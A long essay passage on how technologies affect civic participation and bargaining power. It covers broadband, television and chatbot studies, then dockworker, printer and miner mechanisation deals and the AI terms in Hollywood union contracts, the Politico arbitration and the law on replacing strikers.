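In Italy the effect changed direction. *Politics 2.0* (Campante, Durante and Sobbrio 2013) also relied on the old telephone network, which made broadband cheaper to provide in some municipalities than in others. At first, broadband reduced turnout in national elections, mainly because voters with extreme views stayed at home. Over the same years it helped local protest groups form online. According to the later version of the paper, the negative effect on turnout lasted until 2008 and then essentially reversed as those groups came together in the Five Star Movement. In 2013 the movement won more votes than any other party, a result VoxEU described as the best national showing for a newcomer in postwar Italy.

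Judging by data up to 2008, broadband drew Italians away from politics. Participation took years to recover, and the recovery depended on organisers who had learned to use the new medium, much as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adaptation would suggest. It also left Italy with different institutions. A protest party that organises online can bring voters back to the polls without bringing them back to the parish council or the union branch.

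### When fewer meetings do little harm, and when more do

Putnam had argued that places with stronger associations are better governed. Olken could test this because every village in his Java study was building a road with public money. Villagers were supposed to plan the work and check the accounts at open meetings. His team attended the meetings, and engineers later dug up samples of the roads to estimate the actual cost of building them.

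Each extra television channel reduced attendance by about 3%, but it did not reduce the number of people who spoke or how likely they were to discuss corruption or take serious action. It also did not increase the amount of money that went missing. The people who stayed away may have been those who would not have spoken, although attendance fell more among village leaders than among other residents. Olken warns against reading too much into the result, since television might affect local government in other ways. Still, the meetings seem to have remained effective with fewer people, which attendance figures alone would not have shown.

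Dense networks of associations can also help people destroy a democracy. In *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth counted the clubs that 229 German towns and cities had in the 1920s, including choirs, gymnastics clubs and animal breeders' societies. They compared the density of clubs with how fast people joined the Nazi party. Where the density was one standard deviation higher, people joined at least 15% faster. Party membership in turn predicted how well the Nazis did in elections. Clubs with no political purpose seem to have helped the party because members trusted one another and a recruit could bring in his friends.

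The pattern did not hold in German states with more stable governments, where towns with many clubs did not join faster. Clubs apparently spread whatever politics was gaining support around them. Putnam had acknowledged this possibility in 1995, when he wrote that militias and youth gangs have social capital too. A technology that drew members away from such clubs would therefore not have harmed democracy in every town.

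### Do chatbots reduce contact with other people?

Television and broadband competed for people's spare time, and chatbots might do the same. Unlike television, though, chatbots are mostly used to get things done. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classified a large sample of consumer conversations. About 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% concerned games and role-play. In most of the rest, people sought information, practical guidance or help with writing. A club treasurer who finishes the accounts in half the time can spend the time saved on the club or on watching television. Companion apps, which people open for the conversation itself, are closer to the case Putnam had in mind.

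In the best-known experiment, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At the end, the participants who had used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

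That last finding doesn't prove that chatbots isolate people, though it has been widely repeated as proof. The researchers assigned the voice and topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked longer. Olken avoided the same problem by using the effect of mountains on television reception. Everyone in the chatbot study also used one, so there was no comparison with people who didn't. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, whereas one extra television channel in Java added 14 minutes of viewing.

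Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano did include a comparison group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion bot or play word games for ten minutes a day, and followed them for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw the bot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with family and friends, but this again compares different kinds of people, not the randomly assigned groups.

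This is the better test of whether a chatbot can take the place of a friend, and over three weeks it did not, at least not by enough for a small study to detect. It is a poor test of whether the lost time does harm, because the word games also took ten minutes, so any harm from losing that time would have appeared in both groups and cancelled out.

Another limitation is that both experiments measured loneliness and relationships, where broadband did the least damage. In Britain, friendships held up while volunteering fell. Three or four weeks is also too short for anyone to drift out of a choir, and if Putnam was right about generations, the most important people to study are children who are growing up with chatbots now.

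A stronger study would need some accident, such as the location of a mountain or a telephone exchange, that gave some people chatbots years before others. Few such accidents exist, because ChatGPT became available across most of the world within a few months. Italy's data protection authority blocked it in spring 2023, but only for about four weeks. Employers and schools that adopt AI at different times may offer better comparisons, if researchers also ask their workers and pupils which clubs they belong to.

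## How dockworkers, printers and miners bargained over mechanisation

Television kept members of associations at home in the evenings, while machines in the workplace threatened unions' power to strike. In the mid-twentieth century, three strong American unions, representing dockworkers, printers and coal miners, let employers mechanise in exchange for guarantees. Most of the dockworkers and printers kept their incomes until they retired, but hundreds of thousands of coal miners lost their jobs. Only the dockworkers' union still has anything like its old power.

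### West Coast docks, 1960

In 1960, the longshoremen who loaded and unloaded ships still moved much of the cargo by hand. The West Coast union, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had one contract for the whole coast, so a shipping line could not escape a strike by sailing from San Francisco to Seattle. The union had used this bargaining power to win rules that capped the weight of a load, set the size of work crews and sometimes required longshoremen to restack goods that had arrived on pallets. These rules created jobs but made it harder to use forklifts and shipping containers, the steel boxes that a crane can lift from a ship straight onto a truck.

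In October 1960 the dockworkers' union agreed to drop most of its restrictive work rules. Its *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* with the Pacific Maritime Association, the employers' group, let companies bring in labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need, as long as they did not overwork the rest. In return, the employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. The fund guaranteed a minimum weekly income if machines reduced a man's hours, but not if a fall in trade did, and it paid for benefits such as early retirement. If the union broke the agreement by stopping work, the employers could hold back up to $13,650 a day.

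The guarantee covered "present fully registered" men, "minus attrition", so the employers did not have to replace anyone who retired, died or left. It excluded the partly registered "B" men, who got work only when there were not enough fully registered men. According to the encyclopedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, the B men could not claim the new benefits.

By 1971 containers had removed so much work that the union called its first coastwide strike in 23 years. *Wage Chronology* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1974) describes it as the longest dock strike in the country's history. About 15,000 longshoremen closed the ports for 134 days, with a break when President Nixon obtained an injunction. The hardest question was who would pack and unpack the containers, because much of that work had gone to warehouses whose workers belonged to another union, the Teamsters.

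The settlement of February 1972 guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered men and 18 hours to the "B" men. Employers would also pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that outsiders packed within 50 miles of a port. A federal judge ruled the tax illegal in May, one day after the two sides announced they were putting the contract into effect. The longshoremen kept their guaranteed income but lost much of their claim to the new container work.

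The next contract, in 1973, covered 13,000 dockworkers. Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, concluded in 1979 that membership had fallen but that nobody had been laid off and earnings had risen. His verdict, quoted in Air Freight News, is a friendly one, but later figures support it. By 2026 the West Coast had 16,400 registered longshore workers, 12% more than in 2020, according to employers' data in India Seatrade News (2026). The Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) puts average earnings for full-time registered workers at $243,000 in 2024. Employers publish that figure to show how generous they are, and the 1970s counts may not cover exactly the same jobs. Even so, a workforce of roughly the same size now handles far more cargo for very high pay.

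### New York's composing rooms, 1974

Newspaper printers typed articles on Linotype machines, which cast each line in hot metal. Few other people could do this, and a newspaper that comes out a day late is almost worthless, so a strike hurt a publisher at once. In December 1962 the New York printers' union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, began a strike that shut seven newspapers for 114 days. Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012) says the strike helped put four of them out of business.

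The printers could also keep machines out. When the *New York Post* tried to install a typesetting computer, the local's president, Bertram Powers, demanded half of the savings in wages. The publisher gave up the computer instead, according to *Time*'s contemporary report, *Unions*. The journalists' union was almost as worried as the publishers, because its members would also lose their jobs if more papers closed. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019) describes how publishers even paid printers to set type that was melted down without being used.

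Local 6 finally agreed to automation on July 29, 1974. The publishers in effect guaranteed lifetime jobs to 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *New York Times*, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The *Times* last used Linotype machines to set an issue in July 1978.

The printers kept their jobs but soon lost most of their leverage. Once reporters could type their articles directly into a computer, a newspaper could publish during a printers' strike, and publishers had no reason to replace printers who retired. In 1987 the printers' national union, founded in 1852, merged into the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a much larger union of mostly telephone workers. Some years later, the CWA reported that a contract in Detroit offered about 90 workers with lifetime job guarantees $70,000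 each to retire early. The guarantees were clearly valuable to the workers who held them, since employers would pay that much to end them, but they did nothing to bring in apprentices.

### The coal mines, 1950

Miners had made a harsher bargain ten years before the dockworkers. Steel mills, railways and power stations ran on coal, so a national miners' strike could threaten the whole economy, but oil was taking the mines' customers. John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, decided to encourage mechanisation and claim a share of the proceeds. John David explains in the *West Virginia Encyclopedia* that this would mean fewer miners on higher wages.

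In March 1950, after a month-long strike by some 370,000 miners, the owners of the soft-coal mines agreed to raise pay by 70 cents a day. They also raised their royalty to the union's welfare and retirement funds from 20 to 30 cents a ton, as the New Zealand Press Association's *Settlement of Strike* reported. In 1952 the union's president, John L. Lewis, won another $1.90 a day and another 10 cents a ton, according to Time.

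A royalty per ton suits a union that expects to lose members. A mine that produced a million tons a year would owe the fund $400,000 at the 1952 rate, even if it replaced half its miners with machines. A levy on wages would have raised less as the workforce shrank. The fund's royalty income fell only if a mine produced less coal, shut down or lost customers to a mine that did not pay the royalty.

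Mines closed after the 1952 increase. Time described the closure of the mine at Royal Blue, a Tennessee company town with no other employer, and reported that most Southern coal operators had expected closures. Dissent's *The Breakdown of Labor's Social Contract* says that production fell by 20% over the decade while prices stayed stable and wages rose. About 350,000 miners lost their jobs between the Second World War and 1960, most of them after the 1950 agreement. That count starts from a larger wartime workforce, so it can't be subtracted from the number of strikers in 1950 to find how many still had jobs. Competition from other fuels caused part of the loss, which has continued. By the mid-2020s American coal mines employed about 40,000 people, including non-union workers.

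Lewis had protected miners' wages and medical care, but he had not guaranteed anyone a job. Unlike the printers, many miners lost their jobs under the agreement.

### How a union can shrink while its members stay safe

Suppose a union has 1,000 members, all with guaranteed jobs, and 4% of the remaining members leave each year. If the employer replaces nobody, 665 are left after ten years and 442 after twenty. By then the union has lost more than half of its dues and most of its younger members, even though the employer has kept its promise to dismiss no one.

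The members may still be right to accept. Only they vote on the contract, not the people who might have joined fifteen years later. A leader who turned down a lifetime guarantee for the sake of future recruits would be asking a fifty-year-old Linotype operator to risk his income for people he doesn't know.

To last, a union also has to win the jobs that machines create. The ILWU did this in 2002, when it accepted technology that would eliminate 400 or more clerks' jobs. The employers promised to retrain the clerks and guaranteed every unionised dockworker a job until retirement, much as in 1960. According to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions*, the union also gained the planning of ships, railcars and storage yards, which non-union staff had done until then. The printers had no such opportunity, because the reporters who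 took over the typing already had a union.

### Why the dockworkers kept their power

The dockworkers' other advantage is geography. A power station can burn oil or buy coal from a non-union mine, but a container ship needs a berth, and its cargo has to leave through the terminal's gates. Even a small group of people can stop all the cargo in the terminal if they control those gates.

In November 2026, about 250 security guards from a small ILWU local nearly went on strike at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. They make up about 2% of the workers there, but employers said a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the two ports' cargo, as MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026) reported. Before the tentative deal of November 21, the employers had offered to raise a full-time guard's average earnings from more than $170,000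 a year to $198,000, according to gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026).

The printers' decline fits the gradual disempowerment argument well, but the docks complicate it. They show that an employer's need for workers does not fall in proportion to their number. An employer can automate most of a port and still depend on the few people who remain at a critical point in its operation.

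Governments are also more likely to step in when a union has that kind of power. In 1972 Congress passed a law to force the longshoremen into arbitration, although the strike had ended before Nixon signed it. A federal pay board then cut their raise from 72 cents an hour to 42.

### East and Gulf Coast ports since 2024

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, struck for three days in October 2024 over pay and over driverless trucks, automated cranes and automated gates. Its members had in mind California, where automated vehicles had eliminated hundreds of jobs, according to Fortune (2024). The ILA put the loss at about 600 jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach. The shipping company Maersk responded by citing employers' figures that showed the number of longshore workers there was growing, S&P Global reported. Both claims could be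 true, because more cargo can create jobs in one part of a port while machines replace workers in another.

Nearly 99% of the International Longshoremen's Association members who voted approved a six-year contract in February 2025. It raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63, Fortune (2025) reported. The union announced that it had also won "full protection against automation".

The United States Maritime Alliance's *Master Contract* gives the union less than that. It bans terminals and equipment "devoid of human interaction", as well as remotely operated cranes for unloading ships. But an employer who wants semi-automated cranes in the storage yard only has to give notice and negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. If they cannot agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, and after that an arbitrator decides. The previous contract ruled out semi-automated equipment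 "until both parties agree to workforce protections and staffing levels", which gave the union something close to a veto. Now the union can argue its case, but an arbitrator can approve the cranes over its objection.

The union did get staffing rules in return. Every new yard crane must have its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. If an audit finds that a company has broken the technology rules, the company pays $10,000 a day. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the dockworkers may stop work. New recruits start at $27 or $30 an hour but reach the top rate after four years, whereas the 1960 agreement left the "B" men permanently behind.

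The first big test came in Norfolk, Virginia. The union alleged that in April 2025 its members found semi-automated cranes being installed at a terminal without the required notice. WHRO's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia, CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025) explains that the terminal's operator, which had signed the contract, replied that the state port authority was buying and installing the cranes. The authority had set up the operator as a separate company because Virginia law does not allow state agencies to bargain with unions. When the union sued the authority, the authority argued that the contract did not bind it.

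A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 but left the union free to refile. Chirls wrote in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* that the judge had acknowledged a breach of the contract. This was probably not a finding, because judges normally assume that a plaintiff's facts are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case. Six more cranes arrived in Norfolk in November 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Port of Virginia North Berth Progresses with Arrival of New RTGs* (2026). If other ports can also have an outsider buy the machines, the notice rule will give workers little protection.

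The ILA reported 47,412 members to the Labor Department, up 15% from 2020. India Seatrade News says it is unclear whether automation is significantly reducing demand for union labour.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

These cases are most useful as a guide to when to bargain. All three unions settled while employers still needed them to run the old system, and the printers would probably have got much less if they had settled in 1979 instead of 1974. Workers who expect AI to take over their tasks have the same reason to bargain early. Screenwriters and actors have done so over generative AI.

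Unions bargaining over AI may have less time. The *Times* first aimed to computerise its typesetting in 1964 and took another fourteen years to finish. The ILA's procedure for a new crane can take seven months, not counting the arbitrator's hearings. That delay is tolerable for a crane that will be used for decades, but an employer may update its AI software several times in that time, and each update could change what the software can do.

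Dennis Daggett, executive vice president of the International Longshoremen's Association, accepts in its *Longshoremen Newsletter* (2026) that labour adapted to containers but argues that today's employers intend to remove people altogether. Intent seems a weak basis for this distinction, because the employers of 1960 also wanted fewer workers and got a clause under which nothing in the contract would require them to hire "unnecessary men".

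As Kulveit and colleagues argue, the range of work a machine can do matters more. The container replaced the men who stowed cargo by hand, but ports still needed people to drive cranes, keep records and repair equipment, so a promise of retraining was worth having. An AI system that can do a clerk's job may also be able to do much of the planning and scheduling the clerk would retrain for. Planning is the work that the ILWU took as compensation in 2002.

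Most office workers also can't halt their employer's business by blocking one place. Dockworkers can strike at the port where a ship has to unload, but an insurance company can send its claims to software in any data centre, or to another firm, on the day a strike begins. The law gives some professions similar control over their work, because only a licensed person may sign a prescription or fly an airliner. Their bargaining power may last as long as the licensing rules do, which would give employers good reason to lobby against those rules.

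## Screenwriters, actors and other unions bargaining over AI

In 2023, Hollywood's writers and actors brought most American film and scripted television production to a halt, and both groups won rules on generative AI. They did so even though screenwriters can't block a port and nobody needs a licence to write a script. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) was on strike for 148 days. Fortune (2023) reported that AI began as one of the writers' lesser demands and became the one that resonated most. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, told its members when its strike ended that it had lasted 118 days. Both unions bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates jointly for the major studios and streaming services.

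### What the 2023 strikes won

The writers' contract regulates AI mainly through pay. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces its Article 72, under which AI is not a "writer" and its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for the writing that earns pay and credit. If a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires a writer to fix it, the studio must tell the writer that AI produced the draft and pay at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus the extra sum due to a writer who starts from nothing. Without this rule, the studio might pay only the lower rate for a rewrite. The AI draft also does not count towards the screen credit.

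A studio also cannot make a writer use a program such as ChatGPT to write. Writers who want to use one need the studio's consent, and what they write with it counts as their own work. The two sides left open whether studios or AI companies may train AI on scripts, and the union kept its right to argue that they may not.

The WGA told members that under these rules "AI can't write or rewrite literary material". The clause itself is narrower and does not expressly stop a studio from generating a script. If the studio then hires a writer, it can't pay a lower fee because the draft came from AI. This protects writers as long as AI drafts need a person to make them filmable.

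The actors' contract relies more on consent. According to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, a producer who wants to scan an actor to make a digital replica, a computer-made copy of the actor's voice or likeness, must normally give 48 hours' notice, describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms and get a separate signature. But the producer may refuse to hire an actor who says no, so declining is far safer for a star than for someone seeking a first speaking part. For a "synthetic performer", a character that AI generates without copying a recognisable actor, the producer only had to notify the union and bargain.

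### What changed in 2026

The writers, actors and directors all renewed their contracts in 2026 without a strike. The writers ratified theirs in April with 90.38% in favour, according to the WGA (2026). The actors followed in June with 91.42%, although TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* put turnout at only 19.25%.

The writers kept their 2023 AI rules and added one. A studio that licenses their scripts, or the shows made from them, to train a commercial AI system must notify the union, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers. The studio does not have to pay them. The WGA had focused on its health fund, which was short of money partly because the industry had fewer jobs, and it won changes that should bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years.

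The actors changed more of their AI terms. The main differences appear in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas made from ordinary footage | Rules described replicas made with the performer's participation, such as a scan | The same protections apply without a scan |
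| Digital changes to a performance | No new consent if the result stays within what was "scripted" | Only a script the performer had by the last day of performing the scene counts |
| Replicas from outside the production | Consent required, pay open to negotiation | At least the minimum day rate, plus payments for reuse where a live actor would earn them |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent required | Consent required for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
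| Replicas during a strike | Allowed as far as the performer had already agreed | Banned where the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Must also add "significant additional value", and the union can seek damages |

Producers must also limit who can access a replica, and they remain responsible for it after a sale unless the union approves the buyer. They need a business reason to ask for a scan but do not have to volunteer that reason.

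The hardest argument was over synthetic performers. Observers had expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a "Tilly tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. It would have required producers who used a synthetic performer to pay into a fund what a union actor would have earned in the role. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, two studio sources said this was a non-starter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The two sides settled on the "significant additional value" test but did not define the phrase. Under the test, the producer has to show that the synthetic performer adds value even when compared with a replica of a real actor.

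Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, expects each case to take about a month and thinks the delay and the risk of losing will deter producers. That is plausible for a film with sound stages already booked. A month's delay would do less to deter a studio that planned to use synthetics throughout a series and allowed for the month in its schedule. Advertisers had accepted something closer to the Tilly tax a year earlier. Under the 2025 commercials contract, generating a performance with a replica costs one and a half times the usual session fee, and the union says other terms remove the economic advantage of using a synthetic.

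The directors won control over AI-generated footage, according to their union, the DGA (2026). Their employers will also pay for a programme to train them in using AI, which should be running by the end of 2026, according to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*. *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) describes a smaller contract, for television animation, with expanded AI terms that went to a members' vote in October.

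All three main contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The studios proposed the longer term for more stability, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The writers can't reopen their AI rules until 2030 unless the studios agree. Four years is a long time to go without revising rules that were first negotiated less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. The actors are somewhat better placed, because each proposal to use a synthetic performer starts a new negotiation.

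### Have the studios obeyed?

Evidence that the studios have kept to the 2023 terms is limited, and most of it comes from the unions. The 2023 contract entitles the writers' union to meet each company at least twice a year to discuss the company's use of AI. In 2025 the union's magazine, Written By, reported that the union had met every major studio and had seen no evidence that the studios were using AI to generate scripts or giving writers AI-generated material to work on.

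The studios may have been obeying the contract, or they may not yet have found machine-written scripts worth using. The union would also struggle to detect some breaches. An executive who gets a plot outline from a chatbot and passes it to a writer as his own idea breaks the disclosure rule, but the writer may never find out. In November 2026 the WGA was still asking members, on its *Artificial Intelligence* page, to report any AI they came across at work.

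There seems to be no published arbitration ruling on the AI terms that either union won in 2023, and the best test of such a clause so far comes from a newsroom.

### Politico's two AI tools

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first union contract in 2024. The company agreed to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

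That summer Politico began posting AI-written "Live Summaries" of the Democratic National Convention on its homepage. It also launched a tool that wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers. The union filed grievances in August 2024. The arbitration hearing took place the following July, according to *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* (Roush, 2025).

In November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico's use of both products had broken its union contract. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that no editor had checked either product's output, that the company had left factual errors in the summaries uncorrected, and that it had not given the union the notice or bargaining it was due. This is the winning side's account, and *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring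 errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) also relied on it for the findings.

NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) announced that Politico had agreed in May 2026 to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries. The clause had worked, but enforcing it took 21 months, and the convention was long over by then. A company could have tried out a tool during one election season and accepted the loss later. A contract that let the union halt a tool while the case was pending would be much stronger.

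Part of the ruling may also become outdated quickly. The arbitrator wrote that AI, "as used in these instances", could not "yet" match human accuracy, but a better system might. The duty to notify and bargain is the more durable part of the victory, because a better system would not excuse a company that gave no notice.

### How AI changes the arithmetic of a strike

Arbitration depends on a contract, and a union's power to get a good contract depends largely on what a strike would cost the employer. AI can reduce that cost. In a hypothetical case, a strike that stops all work costs a firm $1 million a day, and meeting the union's demand would cost it $20 million. Conceding is cheaper once the firm expects the strike to last more than 20 days.

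If AI can maintain 20% of output during a strike, the firm loses $800,000 a day, and conceding is cheaper only if the strike would last more than 25 days. If AI can maintain 80%, the firm loses $200,000 a day and the break-even length rises to 100 days. That length is the cost of the demand divided by the daily loss, so it rises faster as AI improves. Going from zero to 20% adds five days, while going from 80% to 90% adds 100.

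Union members can go only so long without pay. If they can last 60 days, a complete stoppage would cost the firm $60 million, and it should be willing to concede up to that amount. If AI produces 80% of output, the same strike would cost the firm $12 million. The union would lose four-fifths of its leverage, even though the firm would still need its members for a fifth of the work.

The example leaves out several factors. Strike funds let members hold out longer, and customers who sympathize with the strikers may stop buying from a firm even while its output continues. The law may limit how an employer uses the machines. A studio can release films it has already finished, so a strike may hurt it little in the first month and badly in the sixth. Output may also fall by much more than the share of work that stops if the few people still needed control a step that everything else waits for,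 as at the ports.

The actors' new strike clause directly affects this calculation. If a studio cannot use replicas of striking actors, it cannot rely on them to maintain its output. Most strikes begin after a contract has expired, though, so the clause's value may depend on whether it still binds the studio then.

The threat of a strike also has to be credible. The actors' minimum rates rose by 7% in the first year after their 2023 strike. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reported that the 2026 deal, reached without a strike, raises them by 3% a year. Lower inflation and a shrinking industry probably explain more of that difference than AI does.

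### May an employer replace strikers with AI?

American law does not clearly answer this question. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, sets out the cases that come closest. Employers may never permanently replace workers who strike over an unfair labour practice, meaning a breach of labour law by the employer. But in *Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court let employers permanently replace workers who strike over pay or conditions, so that a business could keep running.

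Almost thirty years later, in *Fleetwood Trailer*, the Court held that an employer who refuses to take strikers back must show "legitimate and substantial business justifications". It mentioned in passing that an employer might have eliminated a striker's job for genuine reasons, such as a need to improve efficiency. An employer that had automated the work would probably rely on that remark. The union would point to rulings against employers who acted to punish strikers. Gantt cites one in which a federal appeals court saw an unlawful purpose in a company's secret hiring of permanent replacements.

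None of these cases concerned automation during a strike. Gantt proposes that the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, should presume that an employer who permanently automates strikers' jobs is retaliating. The employer could rebut this by showing, for example, that it had automated much of the work before the strike. He thinks the hardest case would be an employer who argued that the strike itself had made workers more expensive than software, and he would require that employer to prove exactly which costs had risen.

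This seems a reasonable way to apply the existing rules, but it would protect only some strikers. A company that installed the software six months before its contract expired would look much less vindictive and would enter the talks in a stronger position. The proposal also would not stop a company from running AI during a strike and taking everyone back afterwards, and the arithmetic above requires only that.

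Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, which would ban the permanent replacement of strikers. The Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* (2026) supports the bill. If it passed, courts might have to decide whether the ban applied to replacing strikers with software as well as with other people.

### Where unions are strong and where AI is

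Hollywood is unusual in having strong unions for writers and performers. Union contracts covered 16.5 million American workers in 2025, the most in 16 years, according to *Workers’ resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025* from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions. That was 11.2% of employees, up from 11.1% the year before, and 10.0% of employees were union members. Coverage was 36.4% in the public sector but only 6.8% in the private sector.

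Strikes have recovered from a very low point. The 30 major stoppages of 2025 involved 306,800 workers, compared with 12,500 in 2009 and almost 1.8 million in 1974. The official figures include only stoppages of at least 1,000 workers, so a strike by Politico's whole newsroom would not appear. A Cornell University tracker, which also covers smaller disputes, recorded 303 stoppages in 2025.

AI is spreading fastest among workers who mostly have no union. Gantt cites a survey in which 27% of white-collar workers said they regularly used AI at work, compared with 9% of blue-collar workers. Using AI is different from losing a job to it, but Molly Kinder and colleagues at the Brookings Institution found a similar gap when they examined tasks. They reported in 2024 that the industries most exposed to generative AI, most clearly finance and insurance, tended to have few union members. Even in journalism,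 only about one in six people at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, and a further 41% said they would join one if they could, according to Pew figures in the Columbia Journalism Review.

The large exception is government, where unions represent many teachers, clerks and caseworkers. But these workers have a weaker right to strike. No federal law gives public employees that right, and only about a dozen states extend it to some of their state and local workers. President Trump also issued an order stripping more than a million federal employees of their bargaining rights. The share of federal workers with union coverage still rose from 29.9% to 31.1% in 2025, so coverage figures can overstate how much unions can bargain.

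Seven of the 13 major private-sector stoppages in 2025 were in health care, where much of the work is physical and many jobs legally require a licence. Many of the workers who can still mount a large strike are therefore among the hardest to replace with current AI.

### Giving more workers a say

The simplest proposal is to turn what Politico's journalists won into a legal right. *Strike while AI is hot*, by the British think tank IPPR, calls for laws requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult workers, or even negotiate with them, before introducing it. The think tank also wants workers on company boards. For people who move between jobs, it proposes a levy to fund personal accounts that they could spend on union membership, training or legal help.

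Sectoral bargaining would go further by having unions and employers negotiate one agreement for a whole industry. In France, about one worker in ten belongs to a union, roughly the same share as in the United States, but collective agreements cover nearly all employees because the government extends them to firms that took no part in the talks. Hollywood has a partial version, in which the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) bargains for the major studios, so none of them can undercut another by ignoring the AI rules. But when an agreement covers workplaces with no union members, there may be nobody there to notice a breach.

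A works council is a body that employees elect within a company, separate from any union. German employers need their council's agreement before they introduce technology that can monitor how staff behave or perform. Since 2021, a council that must assess an AI system can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. German councils may not call strikes, and their influence comes from the law, so it should survive automation better than a union's, at least until a government changes the law.

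Employers often fear that such rights will slow new technology, but the evidence is mixed and mostly concerns machines older than generative AI. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) used a German survey from 2016 and found that workplaces with works councils had somewhat less digital technology than similar workplaces without them. Where many employees did physically demanding work, though, the councils seemed to encourage its use. In *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini studied more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that robots were more common where employees had representatives. Both studies compare different workplaces, so other differences between them may explain the results.

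Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining have better evidence in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). In August 1994, Germany exempted newly founded stock corporations from having to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. Companies founded just before and just after that date should otherwise have been similar. Those with worker directors invested at least as much as the others. But they did not pay higher wages, so worker directors may have left investment unharmed partly because a third of the seats gave them too little power to change much.

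The Hollywood studios have long resisted writing rules for technology they have not yet used. They argue that nobody knows which uses will matter and that a bad rule could block a good use for four years. The uncertainty is real, but a fee on synthetic performers would cost nothing to a studio that never used one, and a union that waits until synthetic actors are common will be bargaining with studios that need its members less. Requiring notice and talks is a fair compromise because nobody has to predict the technology. The 60 days' notice that Politico skipped would also have been a much shorter delay than the dispute that followed.

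Competition is a more serious objection. SAG-AFTRA told members who wanted to ban AI outright that the union has no control over companies that have not signed its contracts. If only those companies could use synthetic actors freely, they might take work from the ones that had signed. Sectoral bargaining would solve this problem within one country, but studios can film abroad. In 2026 the directors asked for more union coverage of members who work overseas, and the studios agreed only to keep discussing it.

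## News organisations when AI answers readers' questions

American newspapers earned $49 billion from advertisers and $11 billion from readers in 2000, according to Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*. Classified advertising, the small notices for jobs, flats and used cars, made up 40% of the advertising revenue, or about a third of the total. People who paid to advertise a used car therefore helped pay for reporting on the local council, whether or not they cared about it.

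Reporting needs this kind of subsidy because, like Olson's farm lobby, it benefits people whether or not they pay. If a reporter's questions stop a council from wasting money, every taxpayer in the town gains. Newspapers funded reporting by selling advertisers the attention of people who came for the sport, the crossword or the classifieds.

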